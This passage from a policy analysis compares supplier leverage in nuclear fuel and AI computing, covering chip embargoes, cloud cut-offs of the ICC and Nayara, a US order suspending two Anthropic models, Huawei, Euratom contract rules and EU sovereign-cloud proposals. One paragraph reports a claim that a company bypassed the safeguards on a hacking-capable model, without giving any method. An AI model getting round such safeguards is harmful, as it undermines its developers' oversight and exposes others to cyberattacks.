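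The failure rate is much less certain. IBM reported hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, many of which needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Without repairs, that would compound to 22% to 46% a year. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or about 18 a year for every 100 chips. But such counts include faults that a restart can fix, and technicians can move working cards out of a broken server.

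*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on a large American academic system and reports that operators would need 5% to 20% spare capacity at larger scale to cover failures, even with repairs available. An f of 0.1 seems reasonable for an owner with good technicians and a stock of parts, while 0.46 is close to the worst case.

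| World growth (g) | Yearly failures (f) | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 2.0% | 0.41% |
| 2.5 | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.3% | 0.17% |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 2.5 | 0.46 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.0% | 0.9% | 0.08% |

On current estimates, the owner's 10% share falls to between 0.5% and 1.3% in two years. Even if no chips failed, it would fall to 1.6% if g were 2.5.

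Hardly any country starts with 10% of the world's stock of AI chips. That stock equalled more than 15 million Nvidia H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The 35,000 Blackwell chips that the United States approved for G42 in Abu Dhabi equal roughly 88,000 H100s, or 0.6% of the world's stock.

The share matters to an owner that competes with others. A company trying to train leading models has to keep up with OpenAI, whose computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, so an embargo would soon leave it unable to compete. The tax office has no competitors to keep up with. With an f of 0.1, it would still have 810 of its 1,000 chips after two years and could read the same documents a little more slowly. If it had never planned to buy more, the embargo would deprive it only of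 repairs. An embargo on chips is therefore a much stronger threat against a country with large plans than against one that already has enough.

### What still ties an owner to its supplier

The tax office's chips would keep running on the drivers already installed. But new AI software tends to need newer drivers, so over a few years the office would have more trouble running new models. Nobody would fix security flaws in the old drivers either. Spare parts are probably the more serious problem, because hardware is harder to smuggle than software.

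An owner may also depend on a foreign company for the models that run on its chips. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* examines agreements between American AI developers and foreign governments, such as OpenAI's Stargate projects in the UAE and Britain. These projects promise national control over computing, but Leicht notes that the data centres need maintenance and a continuing supply of models "at minimum". A developer can also install chips that suit its own models and run a rival's less efficiently. In an embargo, a government that owned such a data centre would keep the building and the chips but could lose the model, as the education ministry did.

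Location checks could tie chip owners more closely to the supplier. Nvidia plans to require foreign cloud companies to use software that reports where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported chips. Reporting a location doesn't stop a chip from working, but a chip built to run only after passing a check could be cut off after it was sold. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, and Nvidia replied publicly that its chips have no kill switches.

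Some American policy researchers have proposed chips that run only with a digital licence, which the owner would have to renew periodically. Such a chip would need resupply much as a reactor does. After a cut-off, its owner could use it only until the licence expired, rather than for years. Makers of larger machines may already be able to disable them remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could do this to its extreme ultraviolet machines in Taiwan.

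### Suspensions in 2025

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to *Life under sanctions* on the site Justice Info.

Nobody disputes that the account was disconnected, but the parties have disagreed about who did it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. That could be true even if Microsoft had shut out one official. Techzine reports that Smith said Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while "disconnecting" Khan. Microsoft later told a committee of the British Parliament that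 the court had made the decision. It then apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for a correction, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. In the corrected account, Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court throughout, which leaves open who made the decision.

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%, lost its Microsoft services because of European law. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and Reuters reported that Microsoft suspended its email and Teams accounts four days later. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft had acted on its own, though neither American nor Indian law required it to, and had locked Nayara out of its own data despite paid-up licences. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the European Commission, and it restored the accounts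 about a week after suspending them. During that week, Nayara ran a large refinery's communications on a replacement email service, without access to its old files.

A cloud company can also cut off a customer without a government order. In September 2025 Microsoft ended access to some storage and AI services for Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after an investigation found that the unit had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians there. Amnesty International (2025) welcomed the decision. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. A customer cut off by one company can go to another, but a government can order all the companies under its jurisdiction to cut that customer off at once.

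### The court in 2026

On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole ICC. The measures cut the court off from American banks, technology companies and the use of dollars, and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it, according to Quell (2026), *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*.

The Treasury issued several exemptions the same day. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog, reproduces the notice, which includes a licence for telecommunications and enterprise software. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) relays a Dutch newspaper's report that American companies may keep supplying and maintaining that software with no end date. So Washington has not required them to cut off the court's software.

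James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, is not reassured by this. In the institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), Sexton explains that the United States can withdraw the licences at any time, and that companies around the world will already be looking to leave because the financial and reputational risk is too great. A court official had said that more than 90% of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025.

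Some suppliers left before they had to. ProcoliX, a Dutch company that sold the court cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts in September for fear of American sanctions, according to the Russian trade site CNews. Microsoft's position is less clear. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reports that Microsoft broke with the court the same month, but the story rests on one defence lawyer's remarks to TASS, a Russian state news agency. If Microsoft had already left, it's hard to see why Washington would have bothered with a software licence.

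The licence gives Washington more leverage than an immediate ban would, because a supplier can threaten for years to revoke a permission but has nothing left to threaten once it has stopped the service. In this case, though, the court might gain nothing by making concessions. It could in principle drop the investigations of Americans and Israelis that the administration objects to, but the administration has also promised to dismantle the court.

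To reduce the danger, the court plans to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German alternative, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. But the ProcoliX case shows that a European supplier can be frightened off too.

European companies have begun to sell protection of this kind. In November 2025 the German software company SAP agreed with Microsoft to keep Microsoft's services running for government clients of its Delos Cloud if a foreign government ordered them stopped, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025).

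### Nineteen days without Fable

The clearest case of a cut-off in AI itself came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm, covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and it did so that night. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an American official who confirmed that the department had sent the order.

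The two sides disagree about the reason. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the model's release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defences. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

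On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American companies and agencies, and on 1 July Fable returned to the public worldwide, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU had won an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days. Chatham House also notes that OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. A foreign customer excluded from such a release might not consider itself cut off, since it never had the service.

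Washington asked nothing of foreign users in June, so the episode is better evidence of how fast a cut-off can happen than of the leverage it gives. The damage was limited. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not under similar controls. A ministry that had prepared could have switched to one of these the same evening and lost only the difference in quality. But one letter removed two models, and the government could have sent the same letter to every American developer.

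The order also did harm in the United States, which may have helped to shorten it. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), so American customers lost the models too. If developers build systems that check nationality, the next order could spare Americans and would have fewer drawbacks for Washington.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, called the ban "a massive wake-up call" in BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere sells competing models.

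### China's own chips

Power over a buyer lasts until the buyer has a good enough substitute, and China has gone further than anyone in looking for one.

Huawei is still far behind in computing power. Its output this year is less than 4% of Nvidia's by the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Even if each one matched an H100, which it doesn't, they would equal only 4% of the stock the world already had in January. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

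Huawei partly makes up for its slow chips by linking more of them together. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system outperformed Nvidia's 72-chip rack by more than half but used about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of power stations, so this approach is tolerable as long as the country can make enough chips.

The growth factor g also matters here. If Huawei doubles its output while the world's additions of computing power grow by a factor of 2.5, its share of those additions shrinks. To start catching up, Huawei has to increase its output by more than a factor of 2.5.

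### Do controls speed up substitution or delay it?

Nvidia argues that refusing to sell to China gives the Chinese market to Huawei. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced accelerator market had fallen from 95% to zero. A protected market gives Huawei revenue and gives Chinese developers a reason to rewrite their software for its chips. McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, thinks Huawei still can't catch up.

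The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on selling accelerators increases demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on selling chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory reduces the supply. Washington has restricted accelerators and chipmaking machines since 2022 and high-bandwidth memory since 2024, so Huawei has had eager customers but too little manufacturing capacity to supply them. Substitution ought to be slowest if Washington allows sales of accelerators but not of the machines, and fastest if it does the reverse. Lutnick described roughly the first policy when he talked of getting Chinese developers addicted.

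Beijing can spoil the plan by refusing the accelerators, as it did for a while with the H20 and H200. Its refusal gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, whatever Washington decides.

The evidence so far suggests that the controls have raised Huawei's share of the Chinese market and lowered China's total computing power, so each side is right about one effect. Four years after the controls of October 2022, the delay in total computing power is easy to see, but the benefit to Huawei may not appear until it has more factories. If China gets a working extreme ultraviolet machine, the argument will change.

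A supplier can lose its leverage well before the gap closes, though. China stood to lose a great deal of computing power by turning the H200 away, but it valued independence more, so the offer gained Washington little. A smaller country can't make the same choice, because Huawei has few chips to spare for export. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach American export law, which makes Huawei a risky second source for anyone who also buys from Nvidia.

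### Open-weight models

The education ministry could cope with a cut-off more easily than either of the other offices. It could use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A supplier can't switch off a copy that the ministry has already downloaded. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading American models.

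A single server can run a large AI model. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up 671 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the weights and process requests. A ministry with thousands of staff would need more servers to answer everyone promptly, but tens or hundreds of chips would be enough, whereas training such a model takes thousands.

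The fallback fails if the ministry has nowhere to run the model. An embargo that covers American clouds as well as American models would leave the ministry looking for chips just when it could no longer buy them. Open weights protect a country that owns chips much better than one that rents computing, and even a few hundred chips are a reserve that a country can use for years.

The ministry would also come to depend on whoever publishes the next version of the model. A Chinese developer could stop releasing its weights, or Beijing could tell it to stop. The ministry's copy would keep working but fall further behind newer models each month. That is a milder threat than a cancelled account, and Chatham House observes that some countries already prefer China's open alternatives to American technology.

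How much a country would lose by falling back on an open model depends on the task. A model several months old is probably good enough for sorting documents, so an American threat to withdraw the newest one would matter little there. The loss is greater in cyber defence, because an attacker may have the newest model. From 26 June selected American companies and agencies had access to Mythos again, while defenders in the EU were still waiting.

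## Rules that buyers can adopt

No buyer can overrule a decision in Moscow or Washington to stop deliveries, but a government can set rules beforehand for what its power companies and ministries buy. It can ban a supplier, or require them to use more than one supplier, hold a reserve, or reject contractors that a foreign state controls. A buyer is exposed for the time it needs to switch suppliers minus the time its stock lasts. A reserve makes the stock last longer, while the other rules aim to speed up the switch or complete it before a crisis.

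### An agency that can refuse a contract

Europe has had a way to enforce diversification since the Euratom Treaty of 1957. A power company negotiates its own purchases of uranium and enriched uranium, but each contract also needs the signature of the Euratom Supply Agency (ESA), an EU body responsible for keeping nuclear materials available to every user in the bloc. The agency can refuse to sign or can attach conditions. It has less power over services. A company that pays Russia only to enrich uranium it already owns must notify the agency but doesn't need its signature.

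ESA set such a condition in 1994, after the German operator Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems had arranged to buy cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union. The agency agreed to sign the contract only if the uranium came from somewhere else. The operator challenged this in the European courts and lost its final appeal in 1999. In the 1990s, European governments also agreed, in an unpublished text, to limit Russian enrichment to about a fifth of the market.

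That ceiling did not hold. *From Nuclear Spring to Fuel-Cycle Bottlenecks* (Szegedi, 2026) collects the agency's figures, and S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026) adds the volumes for 2025.

| Enrichment delivered to EU utilities | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Russia, thousand SWU | 3,239 | 4,647 | 2,450 | 2,735 |
| Russia's share | 30% | 37.9% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
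| EU enrichers' share | 62% | 54.9% | 64.0% | 72.9% |

Russia delivered 12% more enrichment to European utilities in 2025, but its share fell slightly because the utilities, which were adding to their stocks, bought about 17% more in total. The EU's own enrichers gained share mostly from other foreign suppliers, whose deliveries fell from 1.3 million SWU to about 0.55 million. If the EU, Russia and everyone else are counted as three suppliers, the concentration index rose from about 4,800 to 5,800. A rule that rewarded only a lower index would have counted 2025 as a step backwards, although most Europeans would rather depend on Orano than on Rosatom.

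Counting by country of origin can also understate a buyer's dependence on a supplier. Russia supplied 16% of the EU's natural uranium in 2025, but Russia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan together supplied 47%. Russian companies own part of Kazakh production, and some of the uranium from both Central Asian countries crosses Russia on its way to Europe.

Fuel assemblies can take years to arrive after a buyer signs with a new supplier. By the end of 2025 every EU operator of a VVER had a contract with a non-Russian supplier, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*. An EU policy document on EU Monitor forecast that alternative fuel would be fully available by 2027 if regulators approved it, but Hungary's first Westinghouse delivery is not due until 2028. One reason for such delays, according to Szegedi, is that Russian fuel makers can test a new design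 in reactors at home, whereas a Western company first has to find a foreign operator willing to test it.

Nobody co-signs contracts for computing. The nearest European equivalent is the EU's Data Act, which limits how long it takes to switch suppliers. Since September 2025 it has required cloud companies to let a customer leave after at most two months' notice, and normally to complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027 they may not charge for the move. European banks also have to keep exit plans for their critical technology suppliers. These rules help less in a cut-off than when a customer chooses to leave, because an American company ordered to stop serving a customer might not be free to spend 30 days moving its data.

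### What became of the plan of May 2025

In May 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap for ending Russian energy imports. For the following month, it promised trade measures to make Russian enriched uranium less profitable to import, and restrictions on the Euratom Supply Agency (ESA) co-signing new contracts with Russian suppliers after a certain date, according to World Nuclear News' *EU seeks to end all energy imports from Russia*.

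Neither had appeared by August 2026, according to *Russia's nuclear industry remains the EU's sanctions exception* (de Briant, 2026). EU officials told Reuters that there was little political will for a ban and that they expected Slovakia, Hungary and France to oppose one (Abnett and Crellin, *EU's uncertain stance on Russian nuclear fuel holds back investments*).

France probably matters most to whether the EU restricts nuclear imports from Russia. EU sanctions need every member's agreement, but trade measures need only a qualified majority, and the EU passed its phase-out of Russian gas that way over Hungarian and Slovak objections. France has about 15% of the EU's population and no Russian-designed VVER reactors, yet 39% of its enriched uranium imports came from Russia in 2025. Some of this trade involves uranium recovered from spent fuel, which the French operator EDF has sent to Siberia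 because no plant in western Europe could convert it. France, Hungary and Slovakia could not block a trade measure alone, since that takes at least four members with more than 35% of the population, so the Commission presumably expects wider resistance.

The supply figures give it reason for caution. EU enrichment plants can meet the EU's own needs, but ESA estimates that Western countries as a group fall more than 9 million SWU a year short of theirs. The EU also has only one large conversion plant, in France, and its capacity is slightly below what EU reactors use. In 2025, 40% of conversion deliveries were bundled with other services, which makes it harder to replace one Russian service and keep the rest.

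The delay also weakens the case for building enrichment plants in Europe. Boris Schucht, the head of Urenco, told Reuters that further expansion there makes no sense if the Russian uranium now going to the United States might arrive in the EU in a few years. Schucht stands to gain from a ban, and Urenco's order book grew by 28% in the first half of 2026 without one. But his argument is sound, because an enrichment plant takes many years to pay for itself and Russia has over 27 million SWU of annual capacity.

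Little has changed since. In November the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, ruled out a return to Russian energy whatever peace talks bring, according to Euronews' *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of peace talks* (2026). In early December a Commission spokesperson said work on nuclear fuel was continuing, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. Even if the limit on new contracts came into force tomorrow, it would take years to have much effect, because existing contracts cover most of the EU's enrichment needs for the next few years and the guaranteed minimum doesn't fall to 42% until 2033.

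### A second source under Russian licence

Framatome's factory at Lingen in Lower Saxony shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a second supplier. The French company wants to make VVER fuel there using Russian technology licensed from TVEL. In July 2026 the state's environment ministry, guided by the federal one, approved the plan because it saw no legal basis for refusing, according to The Moscow Times' *German Nuclear Fuel Plant Cleared to Work With Russia's Rosatom* (2026). The federal ministry disliked the partnership but said EU sanctions, which most member states had not supported, were the proper tool.

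There is a good case for the factory. A licensed copy of a Russian assembly should be easier for a regulator to approve than a new design, because operators already have decades of experience with the original. Russia also couldn't take back the machines or the German workers' skills.

The bigger danger is that Moscow withdraws the licence, since Framatome might then have to stop production or defend it in court. German patent law lets the federal government order the use of an invention in the public interest, which could keep the factory open. But such an order could not supply Russian components or the technical knowledge that only TVEL's engineers have. While the licence lasts, the factory pays Rosatom for each customer order and could take business from Westinghouse and from Framatome's own VVER design.

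A buyer should therefore treat Lingen as something like a large reserve. It would probably keep producing for a while after a break with Russia, which could leave time to finish testing the independent designs. A diversification rule should not count it as a second source, since one government could still disrupt both sources. ESA's claim about VVER operators holds without Lingen, because Westinghouse has contracts with all of them.

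Europe's licensed clouds have the same weakness. SAP's Delos Cloud, for example, could keep running Microsoft's services after an American order, but it would slowly fall behind without updates from the United States.

### Banning a supplier

An import ban makes buyers switch before the supplier can force them to, and it guarantees customers to anyone building a replacement. Under the American ban of 2024, the energy secretary can grant waivers until the end of 2027. Britain banned most imports of Russian uranium in May 2026.

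The American ban has had little effect on purchases so far. Russia supplied 3.28 million of the 12.71 million SWU that American reactor operators bought in 2025, according to the *2025 Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. That was 25.8%, up from 20.1% in 2024. Russian deliveries rose by 8%, but the share rose mainly because operators bought 16% less enrichment overall. All of the 2025 purchases came under long-term contracts, so they mostly reflect decisions that companies made earlier.

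A Bloomberg story excerpted in nuclear-news' *Kremlin Still Key for US Atomic Power Despite Looming Import Ban* (2026) compares Russia's 26% share with 17% a decade earlier. The EIA confirms the older figure (2.23 million of 12.91 million SWU in 2015), but 2015 was a low point. Russia's share was 42% in 2012, shortly before the end of the programme that turned Soviet warhead uranium into American reactor fuel, so American dependence has fallen a good deal since 2012.

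The outcome in 2028 depends on new enrichment plants. To replace all Russian deliveries, American enrichers would need to sell 6.2 million SWU a year to American operators instead of 2.9 million. This year the US government committed $2.7 billion to expanding domestic enrichment, but new plants take years to build.

Operators can stretch a limited supply of enrichment by using more natural uranium. An enrichment plant does less work, measured in separative work units (SWU), per kilogram of product if it leaves more uranium-235 in the waste. Sobalvarro (2025) assumes 4.5% uranium-235 in the fuel and 0.22% in the waste, which takes 8.7 kilograms of natural uranium and 7.3 SWU per kilogram of fuel. With 0.30% in the waste, the same fuel takes 10.2 kilograms and 6.2 SWU.

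Applying the change to everything American operators bought in 2025 would save about 1.9 million SWU, a little under 60% of what Russia supplied, but would use about 2,600 more tonnes of natural uranium a year. Castillo-Peters and von Hippel, whom Szegedi cites, think 3,000 tonnes could replace all Russian enrichment in the United States. At 2025 prices the extra uranium would cost nearly twice as much as the enrichment it saves, so this would work better as a temporary measure than as a permanent substitute.

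A ban can fail because it comes too early and the government has to keep granting waivers, or because the supplier sells elsewhere, as Russia's growing sales to China suggest. It can also provoke the supplier to stop selling first. Russia's counter-ban of November 2024 put American deliveries at risk three years before Washington planned to do without them.

The closest equivalent in computing is a Chinese rule for data centres with state funding. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told them to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The rule gives Huawei guaranteed customers, as the American ban does for Centrus, but it leaves a much larger shortfall. Russia supplies about a quarter of American enrichment, while Huawei can replace only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Most countries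 have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei, so a ban on American chips would leave them without a supply.

### Holding a reserve

American reactor owners held 118 million pounds of uranium at the end of 2025, nearly three times the 40.9 million they loaded that year. Only 7.8 million pounds, about ten weeks' supply, was finished fuel. Another 51.8 million was enriched but not yet made into fuel, and the rest still needed enriching.

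How long that reserve would last depends on which stage of production stops. If fuel factories closed, it would add ten weeks to the fuel already in the reactors. If only Russian enrichment stopped, the finished and enriched uranium could fill the missing quarter for about five and a half years. The real figure would be lower, because some of the uranium is work in progress and a company with plenty might not share it with one that has run short.

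Europe's VVER operators stocked up in 2023, when EU imports of Russian nuclear fuel rose from 314 to 573 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *Does record-breaking uranium imports from Russia reveal Europe's continued energy vulnerability?*. A country that wants a reserve against a supplier usually has to buy it from that supplier, so a reserve rule raises the supplier's sales for a year or two and makes the trade figures look worse.

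A reserve of fuel is cheap compared with the loss it prevents. At 2025 American prices, the uranium and enrichment in a kilogram of fuel cost about $2,100. A VVER-1200 needs roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which comes to $42 million, and conversion and fabrication might bring the total to $60 million. In the earlier example, a year without one Rooppur reactor cost Bangladesh $420 million in replacement power. The operator can load the spare fuel later, so holding it costs only storage and interest. At 5%, the interest is $3 million a year, so the reserve pays for itself if the chance of a year-long stoppage is above about 0.7% a year.

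Stockpiled chips are a much worse reserve than stockpiled nuclear fuel because they lose value in storage. By the performance measure in the American export rules, fewer than 300 of Nvidia's Rubin chips could match 1,000 of the first Blackwells, which are only one generation older.

The two best-known attempts to stockpile chips had mixed results. Huawei bought all it could in 2020 before TSMC had to stop deliveries. The stockpile let it keep selling some products for a time, but its revenue fell sharply the next year. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that China's largest internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, most for delivery in 2024. Washington tightened its export limits that October, before most of the chips were due. Buyers tend to start stockpiling when they see a restriction coming, and the supplier's government can also see their orders.

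A chip reserve makes more sense if the chips are in use. Stored nuclear fuel produces no electricity, but a ministry that owns a few servers can use them every day and switch them to its most important tasks after a supplier cuts it off.

### Keeping out foreign control

Some governments bar companies controlled by states they distrust from competing for a contract. The Czech Republic did this for new reactors at its Dukovany plant. In 2021 it excluded Rosatom, after blaming Russian agents for an explosion at an ammunition depot, and passed a law that shut out Chinese companies too. That left three of the five interested companies. Westinghouse later dropped out because its bid did not meet the conditions, so only France's EDF and South Korea's KHNP remained.

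KHNP won the Czech tender in 2024 with a price of about 200 billion koruna, or roughly €8 billion, for each of two reactors. Hungary estimated a total of about €12 billion for the two somewhat larger Russian reactors at Paks II, but it made that estimate in 2014, before a decade of inflation. The gap is therefore a poor measure of what it costs to exclude Rosatom. The Czech state is itself lending the money for the first reactor, which a country like Bangladesh couldn't easily do.

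Excluding Russian and Chinese suppliers didn't entirely remove foreign control from the Czech project. Westinghouse argued that KHNP's reactor contained its technology and that exporting the reactor needed American permission. The project still depended on a settlement between the American and Korean companies, which they reached in January 2025.

### Four levels of sovereign cloud

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed similar limits for cloud computing in the Cloud and AI Development Act, partly because three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70% of the European cloud market. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), member states would assess the sovereignty risks of public-sector computing, and public buyers would use a common procurement framework. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act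 (CADA)* (2026) describes the four proposed levels of assurance for cloud services. Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) assesses how American companies would fare.

| Level | Main requirements | Would American services pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU, customer data kept there; provider assesses itself | Yes |
| 2 | Independent audit, infrastructure and staff in the EU, safeguards against foreign access and influence | Possibly, through joint ventures with a European majority owner |
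| 3 | Staff generally EU citizens, no foreign control of the provider or relevant subcontractors | No, unless the Commission recognises the United States |
| 4 | Sensitive data only in the EU, effective control of critical software and supply chains | No |

Services like S3NS, which runs Google's software under the control of the French defence company Thales, might pass Level 2. At Level 1, a cloud company's own government could still reach the data. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that the company could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data. Level 1 would not prevent a cut-off either, because an American parent company would still have to obey an American order to cut off service.

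The act's effect depends on which levels public bodies choose. Blancato estimates that only about 1% of public-sector data, in areas such as defence and critical infrastructure, would fall under Level 4. If governments put most of the rest in Level 1, American companies could keep nearly all their public-sector business.

Blancato points to another loophole. Member states would enforce the framework themselves, so American providers could win contracts in the more lenient states. The Commission left out an explicit preference for European suppliers to avoid American retaliation. France wants such a preference, while Germany favours a more open approach. The proposal would also speed up permits for new data centres, which may benefit American companies most because they are already spending the most on data centres.

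Cost is another objection. The EU has 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and expects to need between 32 and 60, at an estimated cost of €300 billion by 2036. Electricity costs more in Europe than in the United States or China, and more data centres could raise prices further.

The main objection concerning supplier power is that a European cloud would still run on American chips. A provider could satisfy every condition on ownership and staff and still buy its accelerators from Nvidia. Under an embargo, it could keep using its existing chips but couldn't replace or add to them. Sovereign rules therefore protect buyers much better against losing an account than against losing access to new chips. They would have kept the International Criminal Court's email working but would not have helped G42 get its Blackwell chips.

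The proposal also includes a voluntary federation in which public bodies could share data-centre and cloud capacity. This may be one of its more useful parts. If one member state lost its cloud provider, another that had kept spare capacity could lend it some within days.

### Chips Act 2.0

The Commission proposed a second Chips Act in the same package to deal with the chips themselves. The first, from 2022, subsidised factories and aimed to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. That share has stayed between 8% and 10% since the 1990s. Intel abandoned its plan for the largest subsidised plant, at Magdeburg in Germany, in 2025.

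The new proposal also tries to create customers. It would connect chipmakers with buyers in industries such as cars and defence, limit permit procedures for advanced factories to 12 months, and support a European plant for AI chips at three nanometres or below. The estimated cost is €120 billion in public and private money. In a severe shortage, governments would enter a "crisis stage" and share information about supplies. The information could help them ration chips, but it would not give them a stockpile.

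Blancato expects only a modest effect on manufacturing and sees more promise in designing specialised AI chips. A European plant started in 2028 would produce little before 2032 if it took as long as TSMC's first Arizona plant. Its chips would also need high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and, unless Europe built packaging plants too, packaging in Asia. If TSMC owned the plant, Europe would gain no new supplier, just as the US gained none from TSMC's plants in Arizona.

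Both acts still need approval from the European Parliament and the Council, which can amend them. As of August, negotiations had yet to begin, and EU laws of this size usually take more than a year, so neither act is likely to be binding before 2027.

### What a ministry gets for its money

The health ministry in the earlier example rents 1,000 accelerators from an American company. At an assumed $3 an hour for each, the rent is about $26 million a year. If the ministry has prepared nothing, finding another provider, moving its data and testing its systems might take a year. It has no stock, so the exposed period is also a year. The example also assumes that a tenth of the work is essential and that 100 accelerators can do it.

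The table compares three rules. All the prices are assumptions, including the 30% extra that a European-controlled provider charges.

| Rule | Extra cost per year | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | 12 months for everything |
| Own 100 accelerators and keep an open-weight model on them | Between a saving of $0.9 million and a cost of $0.4 million | None for essential work, 12 months for the rest |
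| Move a tenth of the work to a second provider outside American control | About $0.8 million | Days for essential work, perhaps 3 months for the rest |
| Move everything to such a provider | About $7.9 million, plus the cost of moving | None, if the order applies only to American clouds |

Owning a reserve of chips is cheap because the ministry can use them instead of renting. If 100 accelerators cost $4 million and last five years, and electricity and technicians cost $0.9 million a year, the reserve costs $1.7 million a year. The ministry would save $2.6 million a year in rent if it used the chips all the time, or half that if it used them half the time. Some chips would fail each year, but the reserve only has to last the twelve months it takes to switch suppliers.

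For less than a million dollars, a second provider would also prepare the ministry to move the rest of its work, because the ministry's software would already be running there. But the three months hold only if the provider has 900 more accelerators to spare. It probably would not during the present shortage, and if Washington cut off a whole country, every other ministry there would want accelerators at the same time. The provider might also give up the contract for fear of sanctions, as ProcoliX did with the International Criminal Court.

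A small working reserve is the best buy for essential services as long as chips are scarce. If supply loosens when the new memory plants open in 2028, paying for a tested second provider would shorten the exposed period more per dollar. Moving work entirely to a new provider makes sense for the small share that a government cannot allow to be interrupted or read by a foreign power. This costs far more than a reserve or a tested second provider, and the new provider will still need American chips.

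None of these rules would help a government that wants to train leading models, because a large enough reserve would cost billions and be out of date in two years. Such a government has to rely on what the supplier's side is willing to promise.

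## Promises that suppliers can make

A buyer can prepare for a cut-off, but only the supplier's side can promise that there won't be one. Nuclear suppliers have discussed promises of assured fuel since the 1950s, and in return they have often wanted clients to do without enrichment plants of their own.

### Fuel in return for restraint

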